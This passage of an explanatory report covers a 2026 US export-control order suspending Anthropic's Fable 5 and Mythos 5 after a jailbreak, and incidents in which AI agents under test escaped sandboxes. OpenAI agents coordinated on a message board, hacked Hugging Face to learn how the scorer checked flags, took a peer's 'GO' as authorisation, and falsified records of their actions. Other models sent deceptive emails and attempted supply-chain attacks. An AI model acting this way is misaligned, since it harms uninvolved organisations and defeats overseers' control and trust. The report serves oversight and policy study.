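The government could also have tried to control the model's answers. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for building a hacking tool. On this theory, each dangerous answer to a foreign user would be a separate export. But most answers contain no such information, and Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick's letter was about the models and did not mention particular outputs.

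The remaining case is access to the running model, where a user sends a question and gets a reply without seeing the weights or the code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

The government's best reply is distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, access might eventually transfer the technology. But in a similar case, the EAR do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

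The critics have the better argument about ordinary users. When BIS claimed authority over rented computing in November 2026, it could at least point to a physical chip whose use had changed. With Fable 5, nothing had moved and no foreign customer held any equipment, so the order depended on an even broader idea of an export. The government had a stronger case about Anthropic employees who handled the weights.

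A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable's answers were "informational materials" of the kind that sanctions law protects. The government withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

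An internet address can suggest which country someone is in, but the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a German student in Boston. To comply, Anthropic would have had to inspect passports or residence papers for a service that it says has hundreds of millions of users. Checking everyone with an account would not have been enough, because many companies build Claude into their own tools. Greenberg Traurig warned that a foreign employee who used such a tool could receive a deemed export without having an Anthropic account.

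Anthropic could in theory have kept the models running for a few American organisations that had already checked their staff. Arranging this would have taken time, and one mistake could have been a crime. Shutting the models down entirely was the safest way to obey the order, and it also showed every customer how broad the order was.

### What each side believed about the risk

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers of computing power. Rozenshtein summarises the administration's version, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his account, Anthropic refused,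 so the government used export controls as a last resort.

In his letter, Lutnick cited a different danger. He feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign agency could use a jailbreak. But the letter contained no facts about such an agency, and Lutnick may have cited this risk because the regulation he used requires it.

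Anthropic replied on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the technique had found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

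Anthropic's fuller account on 30 June added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness. The company then tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same weaknesses. Every model it tested, including its own small and much older Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

These tests are the best public evidence on the danger, because a jailbreak matters only if it lets attackers do more than they can with the tools they already have. If Kimi K2.7 can do the same work, taking Fable 5 away from foreigners protects nobody, because a US order to Anthropic doesn't affect Kimi. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and it tested known weaknesses, which can be easier to reproduce than to discover.

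Anthropic focused on what this jailbreak had produced, while the government may have been more worried about what the next one would produce. Anthropic itself considered the model behind Fable 5's filters better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled people. It accepted that no filter was perfect and that someone would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually, so it relied on several layers of defence to make such attacks difficult and to detect them quickly. The order makes more sense as a judgement that these defences were inadequate than as a response to the few weaknesses Amazon's researchers found, but the government has not published its analysis.

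The government's motives are harder to judge because it was already in conflict with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and denied that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it.

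*The Anthropic episode*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues for a plausible middle view, that officials wanted to stop a release they considered unsafe and used export control because it was the only tool immediately available. This would explain why an order about a faulty filter in Fable 5's safeguards was directed at foreigners, even though American criminals could exploit the flaw just as easily.

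### What changed before 30 June

The controls were lifted in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned before Fable 5. That order makes sense because Mythos 5 had a small number of known users, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

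Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also rejects more programming requests that are harmless. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned, some users found that coding tasks were more restricted and basic biology questions were blocked.

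According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to new models and a share of its computing power for testing.

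It is unclear which of these changes persuaded Lutnick. The classifier dealt with the particular jailbreak, and the broader commitments covered future models as well as these two. The government also had reason to settle, because a long ban on a leading American model would have alarmed customers of other American AI companies too.

### The precedent

The order set a weak legal precedent because it ended before anyone had established that using a model is an export. The practical precedent is much stronger, because the government took a commercial AI model away from all its users within hours and the developer complied although it disagreed with the decision. Lutnick also kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

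Other developers noticed the order. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. But when a congressman asked Kessler in July how he would get the next company to cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick said on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Given both remarks, companies may reasonably doubt that the scheme is voluntary. After a request from the government, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers.

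One argument for giving the government this kind of power is that a dangerous model could do harm in days, while ordinary rulemaking takes months. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, but wants it used through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. An "is informed" letter is fast but skips that process. It also has little effect on a developer that has already published its weights, because other people then have copies on their own computers.

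Anthropic has proposed a scale to make such decisions less arbitrary and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's results are right. That would favor Anthropic, which wrote the proposal after the dispute, but with a shared scale both sides would at least have to state what they disagreed about.

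Foreign governments also learned that the US government could cut off a service their companies relied on. The European Commission warned that such controls should not discriminate. Americans lost access too, so the episode is weak evidence of a plan to cut off Europe. But European customers have no vote in the United States and could not have applied for a licence on Anthropic's behalf, which gives Europeans another reason to want their own models.

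### What the reversals show about the controls

Most of these suspended or withdrawn controls make poor natural experiments, even though researchers can compare what happened with and without them.

| Control | How long it applied | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | Six weeks | Chinese rare-earth controls, then a trade truce |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced | New administration; buyers hurried to beat the deadline |
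| H20 restriction | About three months | Growing trade in smuggled chips |
| Presumption of denial for the H200 | Until January 2026 | Chinese import limits; Nvidia's halt |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | New classifier and commitments to the government |

It is hard to tell whether the H20 restriction increased smuggling. The Financial Times' estimate of $1 billion in smuggled chips covers roughly the three months when the H20 was unavailable, so the restriction may have caused some of that trade. But smuggling was probably growing anyway. The estimate also ends just when the H20 came back, so it doesn't cover the following months, when dealers' sales should have fallen if the restriction was the cause.

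Few H200 chips arrived after the United States allowed sales, but this is weak evidence that the earlier ban made little difference, because Beijing was blocking imports by then. It had less reason to block them while Washington was keeping the chips out. Requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that the ban had held back a great deal of demand. That figure may overstate demand, because companies that expect to receive a quarter of what they request may ask for more than they need.

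Moolenaar, who opposed the H200 decision, argued that Huawei's recent progress had depended on chips obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip would be worse because Chinese factories had to make it. He took this as proof that the controls were working, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. If his account is right, it is good evidence for the controls on foundries and chipmaking equipment, but it is little evidence on whether selling China finished chips is harmful, which was the issue in the H200 decision.

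The order on Anthropic had the clearest immediate effect, since the models went offline within hours and nothing else explains the shutdown. It probably also led Anthropic to finish the new classifier sooner, although the company updates its filters regularly and might have fixed the problem anyway. The order's effect on security is unknown. Nobody has identified an attack it prevented, and attackers could use other models while it was in force. The defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to repair software lost access to it for two weeks.

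The Affiliates Rule could provide a better test if it returns in January 2027. Researchers could compare exports to foreign companies in which listed parties own slightly more than 50% with exports to those in which they own slightly less. A trade truce or a new tariff should affect both groups similarly, so if exports fell only to the first group, the rule would be the likely reason. Some companies would sell shares to get below 50%, but researchers should be able to count those sales in company registers.

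## Autonomous intrusion into AI infrastructure

The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arose from a fear that people would use Anthropic's models for cyberattacks. A month later, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers, although nobody had asked them to. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser and a command line, so it can carry out a long task by itself. In an autonomous intrusion, agents choose and carry out the steps of a break-in without a person directing each one.

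No account from the companies or investigators involved links these intrusions to chip smuggling. Export controls would not have prevented the intrusions, because the controls restrict who may receive a chip or a model, and the developers and official testers running these models were entitled to use them.

### What Hugging Face is

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models, datasets and small applications. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) cites Jensen Huang's figure of more than 18 million users and reports that Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Businesses that run models with published weights often download them from Hugging Face, and their software may fetch updates and data from the site automatically.

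The site is infrastructure because many other systems depend on what it stores. An intruder who secretly altered a popular model could harm everyone who downloaded it afterwards. Customers also keep private models and data there, which an intruder could steal.

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent has to break into software on a test machine and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access.

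OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that none of its models had solved 198 of the exercises. Some were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to break into the software. Agents working on these exercises kept trying anyway. They found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and then to reach the internet. The 198 unsolved exercises were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed in these messages.

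The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, another research organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

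OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 1,200 were a small minority. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. That figure is weak evidence about agents in general, because it excludes any that had already read the messages and gone back to their exercises.

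These agents ran on two models. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with safeguards that were absent from the test.

### The attack of 11 to 13 July

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them on the message board. The next day agents used some of these credentials, together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run their own commands on the company's servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several clusters, groups of machines that work together. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI describes the incident in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*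 (2026).

By then they had run code on 41 of the production "workers" that process users' datasets. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events.

The agents did much less damage than this access would have allowed. In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or applications, but it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company later reconstructed the intrusion and found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym.

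OpenAI's report describes one closer call, in which an agent altered a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed adding the change to the main code. The proposal was closed, and the change did not reach any released software. Agents also copied some private test data into public datasets, where other people could have found it.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not yet know who was responsible. It guessed that the intruder was using either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. In fact, the model's developer had reduced its safeguards for a test.

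Hugging Face used AI to investigate as well. It first gave its logs to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. The commercial filters slowed the investigation but had no effect on the attackers. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against such filters, and advised other companies to have a model of their own ready before an attack.

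### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the exercises' solutions. OpenAI also describes looking up answers online as a primary cause. METR partly disagrees, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked and that stealing answers was less important.

METR's explanation fits the order of events better. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every exercise. They could produce the right flags, so they had little need for anyone else's. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject a flag unless the agent had obtained it in the intended way. They went to Hugging Face hoping to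 find records of other test runs that would show how the scorer checked this.

Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own systems, where a search for clues about the scorer would look much like a search for answers. METR had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning text the models produced before acting. That text is useful evidence of motive but may leave out some of what determined a model's behaviour.

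The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so it would have accepted the flags they already had.

The agents acknowledged in many of their reasoning texts that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and stopped. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Others refused, including one that wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't", and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. The safety training evidently had some effect, but in most of the agents on the board it was too weak to withstand encouragement from the others.

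OpenAI traces part of the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for completing a task, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their surroundings, and that the rewards had reinforced this. It says only that this "may have contributed" to the attack. METR did not examine the training, so nobody outside the company has checked this explanation.

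### How reliable the accounts are

The basic facts are well supported because Hugging Face and OpenAI had separate records and different interests. When OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation.

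The reported numbers and motives depend more on data from OpenAI. Three investigators spent six days at the company's offices. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier warning signs and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR read come from those days. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions.

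METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to run AI agents that read the transcripts, because there was far too much text for three people. It describes those agents as often unreliable. METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained places where agents had falsified the record of their actions. All the examples it found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed others.

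The investigators also had no access to the main research model, so they could not rerun it under different instructions to see what would have stopped it. Their report is strong evidence of what the agents did, fairly good evidence of why, and weak evidence of how often the model would do so again.

### The warnings before the attack

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they were using for messages. Security staff found a serious compromise the next day, repaired it and let the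 tests resume on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July problem did not understand why the message board mattered. If so, the company had the information but did not get it to the people who needed it. The leaders seem to have dealt with a broken service and a security hole without asking what the agents were trying to do. An agent trying to get past a barrier is likely to look for another way once the first is blocked.

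OpenAI also did not notice the attack while it was happening. Its next alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and concerned a separate intrusion in which agents had gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The investigation of that intrusion led staff to the Hugging Face credentials on 20 July.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and informed Hugging Face that day, then made its role public on 21 July. By 23 July it had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down, and it had locked away the weights. Six days later it found another version of the model still in use and shut that down too, which suggests that a company can lose track of copies of its own models even during an emergency.

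California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI's report says that the agents used flaws nobody had known about. The two claims are compatible, because OpenAI could not have repaired a flaw it did not know existed, but by July it had good reason to expect that agents would find one. It is harder to show that anyone should have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI's report does not make clear whether anyone at the company knew at the time.

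### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Axios reported on 18 August that the pause had lasted two weeks. The company also delayed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It used the time to test its security and moved staff to safety work.

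OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards both because of the attack and because it was worried about the hacking abilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The delay was fairly short, and the company began releasing Astra on 3 September.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, when it began looking for similar incidents among its own tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published on 31 August. These pauses were voluntary, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

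On 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced new precautions, an agent using an unreleased model allegedly got out of its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in. In August the company had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not establish a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI may not have put this alert in that category. If the account is right, detection time had fallen from more than a week in July to minutes, but the response was still slow.

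OpenAI then announced a broader pause, covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the events of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

### Whether it was an isolated case

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review about 141,000 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, according to SecurityWeek's *Prompted by OpenAI Disclosure, Anthropic Finds Its Own Models Hacked 3 Organizations*. On 30 July Anthropic announced that the models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

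In all three incidents, the exercise was to find a flag on another machine in a fictional scenario. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for several developers, set up the environments, which were supposed to be sealed off but were connected to the internet. One model wrote a harmful software package and uploaded it to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download Python code. The AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets and Compromised Real Company's Application* (2026) includes a report that the package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. One of the companies that installed it was a security firm.

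PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, so victims' reports are a poor way to count such incidents. Anthropic found these only by reviewing its records, and a developer that did not review its own could truthfully say it knew of none.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. OpenAI's agents worked around barriers, and many noted in writing that Hugging Face was outside their task. Anthropic's models, by contrast, had a fictional story and an open connection, so they may sometimes have mistaken a real company's server for part of the exercise. If so, the testers were partly at fault, though the effect on the owners of the 15 systems was the same.

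According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have been. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another case of its own, which Irregular had found. The attack on Hugging Face was unusually large, but unauthorised hacking by models under test has happened at several companies.

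The largest count comes from California's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 such incidents public. The complaint mentions the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and RubyGems, which distributes code for the Ruby programming language. "Lost control" is a broad description and, as IBTimes UK points out, does not mean 80 successful attacks. It could include an agent opening a forbidden web page. The gap still matters because outsiders cannot judge how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

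OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The other companies' disclosures partly support this, but they are not a defence against the claim that OpenAI ignored its own warnings.

California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the total would be only $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement or affected user separately. An order controlling how OpenAI runs its tests would probably affect the company more than a $400,000 penalty. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

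### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Incidents found by accident are hard to compare because developers test different models in different ways. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run experiments under more consistent conditions.

Some of these tests measure whether a model can carry out an attack when told to. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In May 2026 a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all of them in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). No model had completed Cooling Tower before. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on The Last Ones could plausibly be anywhere from about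 26% to 88%, but even a single success shows that the model can link all 32 steps without help.

The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms, according to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI's post on an earlier round of these tests. AISI therefore did not claim that the model could break into a well-defended company. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence on that point, since the company had people and automatic systems watching for intruders. These defenses caught the attack only after the agents had gained administrator-level access.

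In late July, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with several models that had internet access. It learned by accident that in 10 of those runs, about 8%, agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The activity had gone on from 25 to 28 July, but AISI contained it within about an hour of discovering it.

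Agents created false identities on the code-sharing website GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to win the trust of people who maintain public software. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software it relies on. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts were unsuccessful and caused no harm that AISI knows of. The paper also says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real.

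The 19 actions came from only 10 runs and, according to Axios, from a few connected behaviours, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. The 17-to-2 split would show that Mythos 5 is eight times as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to act this way only if the two models had a similar number of runs. AISI's descriptions also differ slightly, as its summary refers to one exercise and its technical paper to two.

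A full simulation lets testers study the same behaviour without endangering anyone. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block hacking requests.

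| Test | Did the task call for the attack? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's The Last Ones, Mythos Preview | Yes | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| AISI's Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview | Yes | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| AISI's exercise on the live internet, several models | No | Unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| AISI's supply-chain simulation, GPT-6 Astra | No | Completed in 29.2% of runs |
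| AISI's supply-chain simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Completed in 6.3% of runs |
| Anthropic's review of past tests | No | Three incidents in about 141,000 runs |

The results vary widely partly because they measure different things. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations across a very wide variety of runs, while AISI counted failed attempts in an exercise that happened to provoke them. The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is the fairest in the table because it uses a single evaluation that AISI designed for this behaviour. It suggests that the newer model is more likely to attack bystanders when its safeguards are off, despite two months of extra safety work. Part of the increase may reflect ability rather than a greater readiness to attack, because a model that is better at hacking will complete more of the attacks it starts.

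### What tests without safeguards can show

The models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the public are protected by several layers, including classifiers, standing instructions on how to behave and monitoring for misuse. Testers remove some of these layers to learn what a model could do if the protection failed. The results are a reasonable guide to what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the filters, but a poor one to how often a customer's agent will attack a third party.

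After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. It also found that its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face if the system had been running in July.

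Both findings are plausible, but OpenAI produced them itself and knew by then what to look for. It had improved the monitoring system's ability to recognise the behaviour seen in July, so the system would probably be worse at catching a new kind of misbehaviour. A hundredfold reduction can still leave a problem when a company runs a very large number of agents. Cutting the 8% rate in AISI's internet exercise by that much would leave about one run in 1,200. Few customers set their agents impossible hacking exercises, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

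The word "safeguards" also covers both safety training and the classifiers and monitoring used against misuse. According to Anthropic, the models in its three incidents had their normal safety training but no such classifiers or monitoring. The incidents therefore reflect shortcomings in the training, which customers' models also rely on, as well as the lack of classifiers and monitoring.

A model can also do harm while it is being tested, before it goes on sale. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never intended for release, and only a few people at OpenAI used it, so pre-release product tests would not have covered it. After July, OpenAI began requiring its monitoring system whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. On 1 October, AISI described changes to the security of its own tests, with more still to do.

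OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Anyone who downloads an open-source model can run it without classifiers or monitoring, and can remove much of its safety training. Testing those models with the safeguards off would therefore give a fairly realistic picture of how some people will use them.
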